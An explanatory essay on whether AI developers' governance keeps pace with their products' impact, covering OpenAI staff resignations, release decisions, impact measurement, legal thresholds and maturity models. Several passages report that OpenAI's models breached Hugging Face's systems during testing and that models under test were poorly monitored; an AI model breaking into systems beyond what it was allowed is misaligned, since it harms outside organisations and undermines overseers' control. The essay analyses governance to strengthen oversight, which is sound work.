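# How mature AI companies' governance is relative to the impact of their products

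## What it means for governance to keep pace with impact

Corporate governance is how a company makes, reviews and stops its important decisions. At an AI company, those decisions include which models to train, how to test them, whether to release them and when to withdraw them. The largest developers have products with hundreds of millions of users, and they make these decisions through boards, committees and review procedures that are often newer than the products. Governance keeps pace with impact if it becomes more demanding and reliable as fast as the possible consequences of a bad decision grow.

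David Robinson argues that OpenAI's governance has not kept pace with the impact of its products. Robinson led transparency work on the company's safety team (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026) and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He resigned after three and a half years and gave his reasons in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026.

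Robinson, a safety employee who resigned from OpenAI, objected to what the company calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response. He called his colleagues smart and hard-working and did not accuse them of bad intentions. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him, via TechCrunch, as writing that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable. He pointed to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. If he is right, a company could follow the same procedure equally well every year and still become more dangerous, because each failure does more harm.

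There is a reasonable case for iterative deployment, because laboratory tests miss things and small early failures teach a developer what to fix before the stakes rise. The disagreement is largely about whether the failures are still small enough to learn from. OpenAI replied, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), that it is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. The company added that it is keeping its models' abilities within the limits of what it can control.

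Other staff had raised narrower concerns earlier. Months before the incident, two employees e-mailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible to ship the models on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Five people told reporters that staff had complained about security practices before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

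These accounts concern one company, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of its staff. The e-mails deserve more weight than the recollections, since the newspaper's reporters saw them. The most telling statement may come from OpenAI's own president, Greg Brockman, who wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", and that the company was strengthening its safety requirements as a result, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. He was admitting that, in at least one area, the requirements had not kept up with the models. This does not settle whether OpenAI's governance as a whole is inadequate, which depends on what the parts of such a company are supposed to do.

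### Who does what when a company releases a model

At a hypothetical AI developer, the product team has built a new model into a chat service and set a launch date. Eight days before launch, the safety team finishes its tests and finds that the model can break into a poorly defended company network without human help. The developer has a safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The framework requires extra safeguards for a model with this ability, and they will take six weeks to build. The safety team recommends a delay.

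The executives now have to make a release decision, meaning a decision about whether to put a model into use inside or outside the company. They can accept the recommendation or, if their rules allow it, override it, perhaps because a competitor is launching the same week or because they honestly think the test exaggerates the danger.

The board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Some boards or board committees can also halt a release, but that power does little good if the directors first hear about the safety team's recommendation after launch. Owners rarely take part in decisions about individual releases, but they usually choose the directors. Whether control lies with ordinary shareholders or a nonprofit foundation can affect how the directors weigh a month of lost sales against a risk to outsiders.

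Auditors usually review decisions after they have been made. An internal audit unit is independent of the managers it checks and reports to the board. It would examine whether the safety team ran every test the framework requires, whether the person who approved the launch had the authority to, and whether the promised safeguards exist. An external auditor does similar work from outside the company.

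Many banks and other large companies organize these roles with the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, has long promoted:

- **First line:** the people who take risks and manage them day to day. In the example, this is the product team.
- **Second line:** the people who set limits on those risks and check them. This is the safety team.
- **Third line:** the people who audit the checking. This is internal audit.

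The executives are responsible for the first two lines, the board oversees the whole arrangement, and external auditors are outside it. The product team knows its own product best, but it also has the most to gain from launching on time, so someone else should judge whether the product is safe. The safety team can also make mistakes or grow used to approving things, so someone uninvolved in its work should review it.

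The model fits AI developers imperfectly. Safety researchers often both build safeguards and evaluate them. If the same five people design a filter that blocks hacking requests and then grade it, the company has a first and second line on its organization chart, but the second provides no independent check. The model also doesn't specify who can stop a launch. In the imagined release, even if the product team reported its risks honestly, the safety team tested well and the auditors confirmed all of it, the executives could still launch on the original date.

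### Maturity, impact and proportionality

A governance process is a company's standing arrangement for making, reviewing and stopping consequential decisions. The process is mature to the extent that the company has defined it, follows it, measures it and corrects it, rather than improvising. Published standards use these qualities to define numbered levels of maturity, and recent disputes at OpenAI illustrate each quality.

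*Defined* means that people know the rules before they act. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the company's oversight bodies. OpenAI had accused them of mishandling confidential information (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, 2026). The three replied that they had followed the working norms of the time. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni called well-defined internal procedures "an essential safety mechanism" and warned that staff could no longer tell what might get them fired. This is one side's account of a disputed dismissal, but whoever was right, if experienced staff and their employer disagree about what a rule was, it was probably not clear enough.

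*Followed* means that practice matches the rule. OpenAI publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to Superalignment, a team working on how to control future, highly capable systems. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in 2024 and wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Lawfare. A numerical pledge is easy to check, at least for people inside the company, but Leike's complaint suggests that setting a number was not enough to get the team what it needed.

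*Measured* means the company collects evidence on whether a process works. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives were complaining about a gap in this kind of evidence. A company that does not watch its models closely during tests has little basis for saying the tests are secure.

*Corrected* means the company changes the process when evidence shows a fault. Brockman's promise of stronger safety requirements is a correction, but it came after a breach of another organization's systems. A more mature process would have caught more of the problem beforehand.

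Impact is the effect of a company's models and products on people outside the company, including effects that have already occurred and those that are credibly possible. Possible effects matter because a company that waited for harm before strengthening its governance would always act too late. They also matter because a model can affect outsiders before it has any customers, as happened at Hugging Face, where counting users would not have revealed the risk.

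Proportionality is the principle that governance should become more demanding as possible harm grows. A nuclear power plant, for example, needs stricter safety rules than a restaurant kitchen. Few people dispute the principle in the abstract, but they disagree about where AI developers belong on that scale. Robinson puts them near the power plant. He wants layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's error does not end in catastrophe. In a line that Constantin quoted, he wrote that AI companies do not know how to work this way, "but other people do".

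The comparison with nuclear power is useful but incomplete. Engineers can study the failures of one reactor design for decades, whereas an AI developer may replace its flagship model within months and find that the new one has abilities nobody planned for. AI developers can adopt layers of backup fairly easily, but slow planning is harder because it would mean releasing models less often, which is a commercial decision as much as a technical one.

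### Why the same procedure can be adequate in one company and inadequate in another

Whether a governance procedure is adequate depends on the impact of the product it governs. Suppose that two developers use the same release review, that it misses a serious fault in one release in a hundred, and that each such fault seriously harms one user in 10,000. These figures are invented, but with them each release would seriously harm an average of one person per million users, so the same review would allow more harm at the developer with more users.

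| | 50-person laboratory | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 500 million |
| Releases per year | 2 | 20 |
| Releases with a missed serious fault | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Average number of people harmed per faulty release | 0.1 | 50,000 |
| Expected number of people harmed per year | 0.002 | 10,000 |

The review is equally good at both companies, but the laboratory can expect to harm one person every 500 years, while the large developer can expect to harm an average of 10,000 people a year. In practice, the large developer would have a faulty release about every five years, and each one would harm 50,000 people. A reasonable person might accept this quality of review at the laboratory but not at the large developer.

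The large developer could add a second review that also misses one fault in a hundred. If the two reviews miss unrelated faults, only one release in 10,000 goes out with a serious fault, and the expected harm falls from 10,000 people a year to 100. If both reviews rely on the same test results, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the second review adds almost nothing. Extra checks help to the extent that they are independent of one another, which is the practical argument for both Robinson's layers of backup and the separation in the three lines model.

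The table makes small companies look safer than they may be. A 50-person laboratory whose model can break into networks could harm many people who have never used its products, so its number of users is the wrong measure of its impact, and a light review would not be adequate.

### Three tests that can disagree

People who argue about whether a company's governance is adequate often have different tests in mind. There are at least three:

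- **The process test:** the right processes exist, and the company uses them.
- **The independence test:** someone who does not stand to gain from a release can say no and make it stick.
- **The outcome test:** the results for people outside the company are acceptable.

OpenAI's record in 2026 shows that a company can pass the process test and fail the outcome test. Around the time of Robinson's resignation, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin noted. OpenAI passed the process test on that occasion, because it had safety tests, applied them and acted on an unwelcome result. But its models had breached another organization's systems earlier in the year, which is a clear failure of the outcome test. The process may have improved in between, or OpenAI's tests of a finished model before launch may have been better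 than its controls on models still under test.

Neither event shows whether governance passes the independence test. An outside director with a veto might have stopped the Astra launch, or the executives might have stopped it because they agreed with the result. Outsiders would see the same decision either way, but only a veto would protect the public when the executives disagreed. The two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives evidently could not get their way, but that is weak evidence too, since no company can let every worried employee halt its work. It matters more whether their warning could have reached someone with the authority to act on it and no stake in the launch date.

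A company can also pass the independence test but fail the process test. For example, a board committee may have an undisputed right to halt any release, but if no rule requires anyone to send it the test results, its members may not know when to use that right.

Although the outcome test seems the most natural of the three, since governance is meant to prevent harm, a company with a bad process can pass it for a long time by luck. The large developer in the table has about an 82 percent chance of getting through a year without a faulty release and about a 55 percent chance of getting through three, so an observer who looked only at outcomes over three years would more likely than not conclude that the review was fine. For rare and very large harms, only the process and independence tests can give a warning in time.

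A company can write procedures and appoint independent directors without changing how it behaves, so these measures can make its governance look more mature than it is. Robinson said that OpenAI's problem was its culture, not a missing rule. If so, a list of the company's policies would reveal little. Better evidence would be what its managers did when a safety rule conflicted with a launch date.

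An assessor should therefore begin with the company's impact, because impact determines how much its governance has to achieve. The assessor then chooses a standard and adds whatever the law and the company's own pledges require. Next, the assessor examines the board, the release decisions, the audits and the channels for staff to raise warnings, and tests the findings against real incidents. Finally, the assessor scores the company and compares its score with its impact over time.

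## Measuring how much impact a company's products have

An assessor can measure at least four aspects of impact. Reach is how many people and organizations use a company's products or depend on them. Hazard is the damage a model could do if someone misused it or its developer lost control of it. Realized harm is the damage that has already occurred. Growth is how quickly the other three are changing. A company can be low on one measure and high on another. For example, a small laboratory with almost no users has little reach, but its hazard is high if its model can break into networks.

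### Reach: users, revenue and dependence

The number of users is usually the easiest figure to find. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. In the European Union, 159.1 million people use its search function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) calls them "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users there.

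User totals count someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe the same as someone who talks to it for three hours every night. They also leave out people who don't use the product but are affected by it, such as a job applicant whose résumé an employer ranks with it.

Dependence on a developer's models is harder to count. Suppose a payroll company builds its software on one developer's model and serves employers with two million staff in total. The developer has gained one customer, but an update that changes how the model handles overtime could affect two million people. An assessor could ask the developer's largest business customers what would stop working if the model went offline for a day, and how long they would need to switch to another.

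Revenue reflects some of this dependence, because businesses that use a model heavily pay more for it. But revenue leaves out free users and everyone who downloads a model its developer gives away.

Spending on computing is a poor substitute for either figure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of that paid for research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Using the total to measure how much people use Claude would overstate its use more than threefold.

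### Hazard: what a model could do

Hazard depends on what a model can do, who can access it and how well its safeguards work. Developers test for specific dangers, such as help with hacking or biological weapons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a more general measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model should complete with a given reliability. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of ten hours would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take an expert ten hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026.

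A horizon of 27 hours is less exact than it sounds. Long tasks are expensive to time, and according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of the test had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR estimated the other times. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

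Models are also weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious objection to using time horizons to predict how much ordinary work AI can take over. The gap matters less for hazard, because an attacker can choose tasks that suit the model and try again after a failure. For example, a model that can break into a certain kind of system half the time has about a 97 percent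 chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

Even an accurate time horizon would measure ability on software tasks, not impact. A model does less damage if only 20 vetted security companies can use it than if anyone can. Some hazards also require little ability. For example, a chatbot that can't write code can still encourage a user's delusions.

Much of the best evidence about hazard is inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what it had to leave out.

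Anthropic also publishes figures about itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Until those evaluators have checked the figures, an assessor should record them as self-reported.

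### Realized harm: the example of 0.15 percent

Counts of realized harm depend heavily on who notices and reports it, even though realized harm seems the most solid measure of impact because it has already happened. Incident lists include only the failures that journalists, researchers or companies discovered, so a company with few recorded incidents may be safe or may just be little known. A lawsuit's claims are only allegations until a court rules on them, which can take years, and a confidential settlement may leave outsiders with no finding.

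Large companies have a further problem of scale, because a tiny percentage of their users can be a great many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, the calculation is:

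800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

Applying the same method to a rate of 0.07 percent gives 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Adding this to the 1.2 million would double-count the people who show both kinds of signs. Multiplying 1.2 million by 52 could also overstate the yearly total, because many of the same people may be counted in more than one week.

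These numbers do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone, because any service with 800 million users will have many who think about suicide. Finding out whether ChatGPT makes such thoughts worse would require comparing its users with similar people who do not use it, or following the same people over time. Even a higher rate among users would not prove that ChatGPT was the cause, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress.

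Some of the signs are also false alarms. OpenAI says its detector must wrongly flag some conversations to catch a useful share of the real cases. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of every million users are planning suicide, and that the detector catches 800 of them and misses 200. If it also wrongly flags 7 in every 10,000 of the other users, or about 700 people, it flags 1,500 users in total. That is 0.15 percent of all users, and almost half of them were flagged by mistake.

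How the model responds is more directly relevant to harm. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent, but the number that remain can't be calculated without a starting rate. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated model met the company's standard 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 9 percent failure rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people get a bad response each week. The standard is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

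The 1.2 million figure is still useful as a measure of exposure. If a careless update made the model respond badly to an additional 1 percent of these people, that would affect 12,000 more vulnerable people a week. A company with this much exposure needs to test its updates on such conversations before releasing them, whether or not its product causes anyone's distress.

### Growth: how soon the measurements go out of date

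Growth matters because governance takes time to build. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, if a company designs a safety review for models with three-hour horizons and needs a year to put it into practice, it will first use the review on models with thirty-hour horizons. According to METR, the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was around seven months, so horizons slightly more than tripled each year.

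The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. It changed by less than 10 percent in every version of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, although the data could not rule out a bias from METR giving its harder tasks to stronger human testers. Other measures also suggest that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined.

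An AI model with a time horizon ten times longer is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found an example in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth in capability is therefore a good reason to reassess a company soon, but it does not show how much stricter the company's governance should become.

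*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Since most of its computing goes to research, this growth is a better sign of how hard the company is working on future models than of how many people use its current ones.

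### The triggers that laws use instead of impact

Legislators need a test that companies can apply to themselves, so they use simple numbers as stand-ins for impact. Companies take on extra duties when they or their models exceed a set threshold.

| Stand-in | Trigger | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act; 10²⁶ in California's SB 53 | Models that take a great deal of computing to train, even before release | Capable models that need less computing |
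| Revenue | More than $500 million a year in SB 53, for developers that also meet the compute test | Established businesses that can afford more controls | Developers that give models away or live on investors' money |
| Users | 45 million a month in the EU, under the Digital Services Act | Mass-market services | Dangerous models with few users, and people affected through other companies' software |

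Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when the model has no users, revenue or harms to measure.

The weakness of measuring impact by training compute is that developers keep learning to build more capable models with less of it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That total includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. California's law also counts those stages.

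SB 53 covers Anthropic only if the company has trained, or started to train, at least one model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A commenter on backslashN's post pointed out that Anthropic's statement does not rule out that its Mythos and Fable models used more. If either did, the law covers the company, but its duties for individual models do not apply to the Claude models below the threshold. A developer whose models all stayed below 10²⁶ would avoid the law's duties on frontier developers, even if it earned $50 billion a year. The EU's threshold is lower, so a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above it but below California's.

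Anthropic accepts that California's threshold is too high. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, the company has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for proposing a rule likely to burden it more than most rivals, though outsiders cannot easily check the comparison because developers usually keep their training compute secret.

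Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and would fall below a threshold cut tenfold to 10²⁵ soon afterward. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would bring in more models that are no longer remarkable.

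OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers base common limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on loss alone could miss much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. Direct tests of dangerous abilities are closer to what legislators care about, but they are harder to standardize, and a developer can run them only once it has a model to test.

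Revenue reflects a company's ability to pay for controls better than it reflects danger. It also lags, because California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $200 million in 2026 and $800 million in 2027 would not meet the test until 2028. That is a long delay if its models' time horizons grow tenfold in a year.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, because of its user numbers, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's search function alone had about three and a half times as many users as the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027, more than four years after ChatGPT's launch, to comply with the extra duties. It is unsettled whether those duties fully cover ordinary conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the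 web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including them as a "related system". An assessor has no reason to wait for this to be settled, since a bad response can hurt someone whether or not ChatGPT searched first.

Which companies a law covers depends as much on how it combines its triggers as on where it sets the thresholds. California imposes its heaviest duties only on companies with both high compute and high revenue, so a company below either threshold avoids them. A law that required either high compute or high revenue would cover those companies, but it would also burden some whose products are fairly harmless. A company that meets none of the triggers has fewer legal duties, but its impact may still be large.

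### Benefits and the cost of delay

Products can also save time, teach people and help them in a crisis, and a company that delays a good product withholds those benefits. A slow review can do harm when it delays a safety improvement, such as OpenAI's update for sensitive conversations. Suppose the old model responded badly to 2 percent (an invented figure) of the 1.2 million people a week who showed signs of suicidal planning, which is 24,000 people. A 65 percent reduction in bad responses would lower that to 8,400. Each week of delay would then leave 15,600 people with a bad response that the update would have prevented, and a six-week review would leave almost 94,000.

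How much a delayed release hurts users depends on what they would use in the meantime. If a competitor already offers something nearly as good, postponing a valuable product by a month hurts users little, although it may cost the company a lot. An assessor should distinguish the harm to users from the cost to the company, because executives under pressure to launch can easily confuse them.

Subtracting harms from benefits to get one net figure hides who gains and who loses. If a model saves a million programmers an hour a week and also helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the time saved does not help the hospital's patients. Benefits are a good reason to decide quickly and carefully, but they do not make an independent check less necessary.

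### An impact profile

The profile below gathers the measurements on one page. For each one, the assessor records a figure, its date, who produced it and its biggest gap. The assessor leaves a figure blank rather than guessing, and notes in the last column if a company refused to give one.

The assessor then rates reach, hazard and realized harm separately. Low means the company could repair the worst credible result of a bad decision. High means that result could include deaths, serious harm to thousands of people or irreversible damage. Medium covers everything in between. The overall rating should be the highest of the three rather than their average, because averaging would let a low rating for reach offset a high rating for hazard. The faster the growth, the more often the assessor should repeat the ratings. Once a year is not often enough for a developer of frontier models, because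 those models' time horizons (the length of the tasks they can complete) may double in less than four months.

| Question | Figure and date | Who produced it | Biggest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reach** | | | |
| How many people use the products each week or month? | | | |
| How much revenue comes from consumers, and how much from businesses? | | | |
| What would stop working if the main model went offline for a day? | | | |
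| *Rating: low, medium or high* | | | |
| **Hazard** | | | |
| What is the most dangerous thing the strongest model did in tests, including models not yet released? | | | |
| Who can use that model, and which safeguards have outsiders tested? | | | |
| *Rating: low, medium or high* | | | |
| **Realized harm** | | | |
| Which incidents, injuries and court findings involve the products? | | | |
| How many vulnerable people use them, and how often does the model respond badly? | | | |
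| *Rating: low, medium or high* | | | |
| **Growth** | | | |
| How long do users, revenue and capability each take to double? | | | |
| **Benefits** | | | |
| Who gains from the products, and what would they use instead during a delay? | | | |
| **Legal triggers** | | | |
| Which thresholds has the company crossed, and which will it cross within a year? | | | |
| **Overall rating and date of next assessment** | | | |

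## Choosing a standard: maturity levels and rules that rise with size

After rating a company's impact, an assessor needs a standard for its governance. One option is a maturity scale, which describes stages from improvised work to work that people measure and correct. This is the better option for judging how well a company does a task. To make sure the company does the task at all, it is better to use rules that increase with size, as in banking, where a growing company has to add particular committees, officers and audits.

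### The five levels of the Capability Maturity Model

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began work on one of the best-known maturity scales in 1986. The US government wanted a way to judge its software contractors at a time when software projects often ran very late and cost twice their budget. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) defines the maturity of a process as the extent to which it is "explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled, and effective". The model's five levels are Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Managed and Optimizing.

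The levels describe software projects, but they also fit how an AI developer handles a dangerous test result. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a tester finds shortly before launch that a new model can break into a company network.

At level 1, Initial, people improvise. The tester mentions the result in a chat channel, and a senior researcher who happens to read it persuades the product team to wait. The outcome may be excellent, but it depends on that researcher, and if she is on vacation, the model may launch on schedule despite the result.

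At level 2, Repeatable, a team that handled one dangerous result well can do it again. Its launch plan leaves time for testing, one manager is responsible for reporting results, and the company checks that the team follows its own procedure. Other teams may follow different procedures. The chat team might report results to the safety team, while the coding agent team reports only to its product head.

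At level 3, Defined, the whole company shares one written procedure, which teams can adapt for good reason. It covers which results count as dangerous, who must hear about them and how soon, who decides what to do, and what must happen before the launch. The company also trains people for their roles, so the tester knows whom to tell.

At level 4, Managed, the company sets numerical targets for the procedure and measures how well it works. It might record how many hours each test result takes to reach the decision-maker, and how often dangers that testers missed turn up after launch. If results normally arrive within a day and one takes nine days, managers find out why.

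At level 5, Optimizing, the company looks for the causes of its errors and changes the procedure to prevent them. If most late reports come from tests that contractors run, it might let contractors report directly to the safety team. It would try this on one model first and compare the delays before and after.

A company reaches a level only if it meets every goal for that level. Paulk and colleagues also advise against skipping levels. If a company writes a detailed procedure before its managers have learned to plan realistic launches, they will probably sacrifice the procedure when they fall behind schedule. Paulk and colleagues write that processes without the right foundation "fail at the very point they are needed most", which is under stress. OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff to test as quickly as possible so that a model could ship on time, which creates that kind of stress.

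Paulk and colleagues estimate that a software organization can take several years to get from level 1 to level 2, and around two years for each level after that. In 1993 they knew of so few organizations at levels 4 and 5 that they described those levels partly by analogy with other industries.

Level 4 is especially difficult for dangerous test results because a company may have few of them to measure. A developer with a 26 percent error rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of handling ten such results correctly in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect record on ten cases therefore can't rule out an error rate of nearly 26 percent with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 1 percent with the same confidence would take about 300 correct decisions in a row.

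### Adapting maturity levels to AI

Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, based a maturity model for AI on the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is voluntary and recommends activities under four headings: mapping risks, measuring them, managing them and governing the work across the company. It does not include a way to score how well a company does these things, so Dotan and colleagues turned the recommendations into 60 statements, grouped into nine topics. One statement is "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to our AI systems".

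An evaluator rates the company low, medium or high on three qualities. Coverage is how many of the recommended activities the company carries out. Robustness is how well it carries them out, including whether the work is regular, has enough resources and adapts to change. Input diversity is how wide a range of people inside and outside the company contribute. A low rating is worth one point, a medium rating two and a high rating three, and the total determines a score from 1 to 5:

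| Total points | Score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 |

Suppose a developer tests for every danger on its list (three points). Its testers are trained but have too little time (two points), and it consults only its own engineers (one point). These six points give it a score of 3. If it gives the testers all the time they need, it has seven points but still scores 3. It could reach 4 by also consulting a few outside security experts. A company that could fix only one problem before a launch might sensibly choose the testing time, even though its score would not change.

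The model has some advantages for judging companies of different sizes. Dotan and colleagues point out that several earlier scales assume a company writes policies before putting them into practice, as is common at large corporations. A start-up may test its AI models carefully for a year before anyone writes a policy. With Dotan and colleagues' model, evaluators give credit for either route. They also distinguish between finding no evidence of an activity and finding evidence that the company does not do it. This distinction is useful to outsiders, who often see only what a company publishes.

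Its use of averages is riskier. Evaluators can score each of NIST's four headings by averaging the scores for individual statements. If a company scored 5 on three statements and 1 on whether anyone can stop a dangerous release, its average would be 4. Under the Capability Maturity Model, a company that misses one of a level's goals does not reach that level. This stricter approach is better for rare and very large harms, because one gap may be enough to cause a disaster.

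The scores are also quite subjective. Dotan and colleagues tried their model on a convenience sample that included start-up leaders, investors and AI ethics experts, and they expect evaluators to interpret the evidence very differently. If two people each score a different company, a one-point gap may only reflect a difference between the evaluators.

*The Moral Check* (2026) proposes that a company reach maturity level 4, with a score of at least 80 and a pass on a separate condition, before deploying "high-consequence AI models". The proposal sensibly makes the required maturity depend on what a model could do. But if AI developers improve as slowly as software contractors did, a company at level 2 would need about four years to qualify. Few developers look close to qualifying, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave 12 AI companies a median score of 20 percent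 for risk governance. A regulator that adopted the rule would face strong pressure to certify companies that did not qualify.

### How US banking rules rise with size

A bank that fails can hurt its depositors, other banks and the businesses that borrow from it, and a large bank can usually hurt more of them. US regulators therefore add governance requirements as a bank's assets grow. The thresholds in force in early December 2026 include:

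| Total assets | Requirement |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | Independent audit reporting, and an audit committee that meets basic requirements |
| $5 billion | An audit committee that meets stricter requirements |
| $50 billion | A board risk committee and a chief risk officer |
| $100 billion | One of four categories of stricter standards, the toughest of which is for the banks most important to the global financial system |

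The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) sets the two lower thresholds, which apply to insured banks, and raised them on January 1, 2026. Audit reporting had previously started at $500 million, according to Reg Report's *FDIC bumps independent audit reporting threshold to $1 billion; more* (2025). The Federal Reserve sets the two higher thresholds, which apply to the holding companies that own banks. The four categories date from the Federal Register's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019).

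The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) sets specific requirements at $50 billion. Overseeing risk must be the committee's only job. It must meet at least once a quarter, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial company. Its chair can't have been an officer or employee of the company in the previous three years. The chief risk officer reports to both the committee and the chief executive, so the chief executive can't easily keep bad news from the directors. The officer's pay must be consistent with giving an objective view of the risks.

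An outsider with the right documents could check most of these requirements in an afternoon, but it would take longer to find out whether the committee has ever changed a decision. In addition to this checklist, the Federal Reserve requires the company's risk management to be "commensurate with its structure, risk profile, complexity, activities, and size".

A bank must meet the $50 billion requirements from the first day of the ninth quarter after its average assets reach that threshold. A company that crossed it in February 2027 would have until April 1, 2029. If it grew by 40 percent a year, it would have about $98 billion by February 2029, almost double the threshold, and could still lack a risk committee. Companies above $100 billion get less time when they move to a different category. Under the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, they have until the start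 of the second quarter after the change, which is three to six months.

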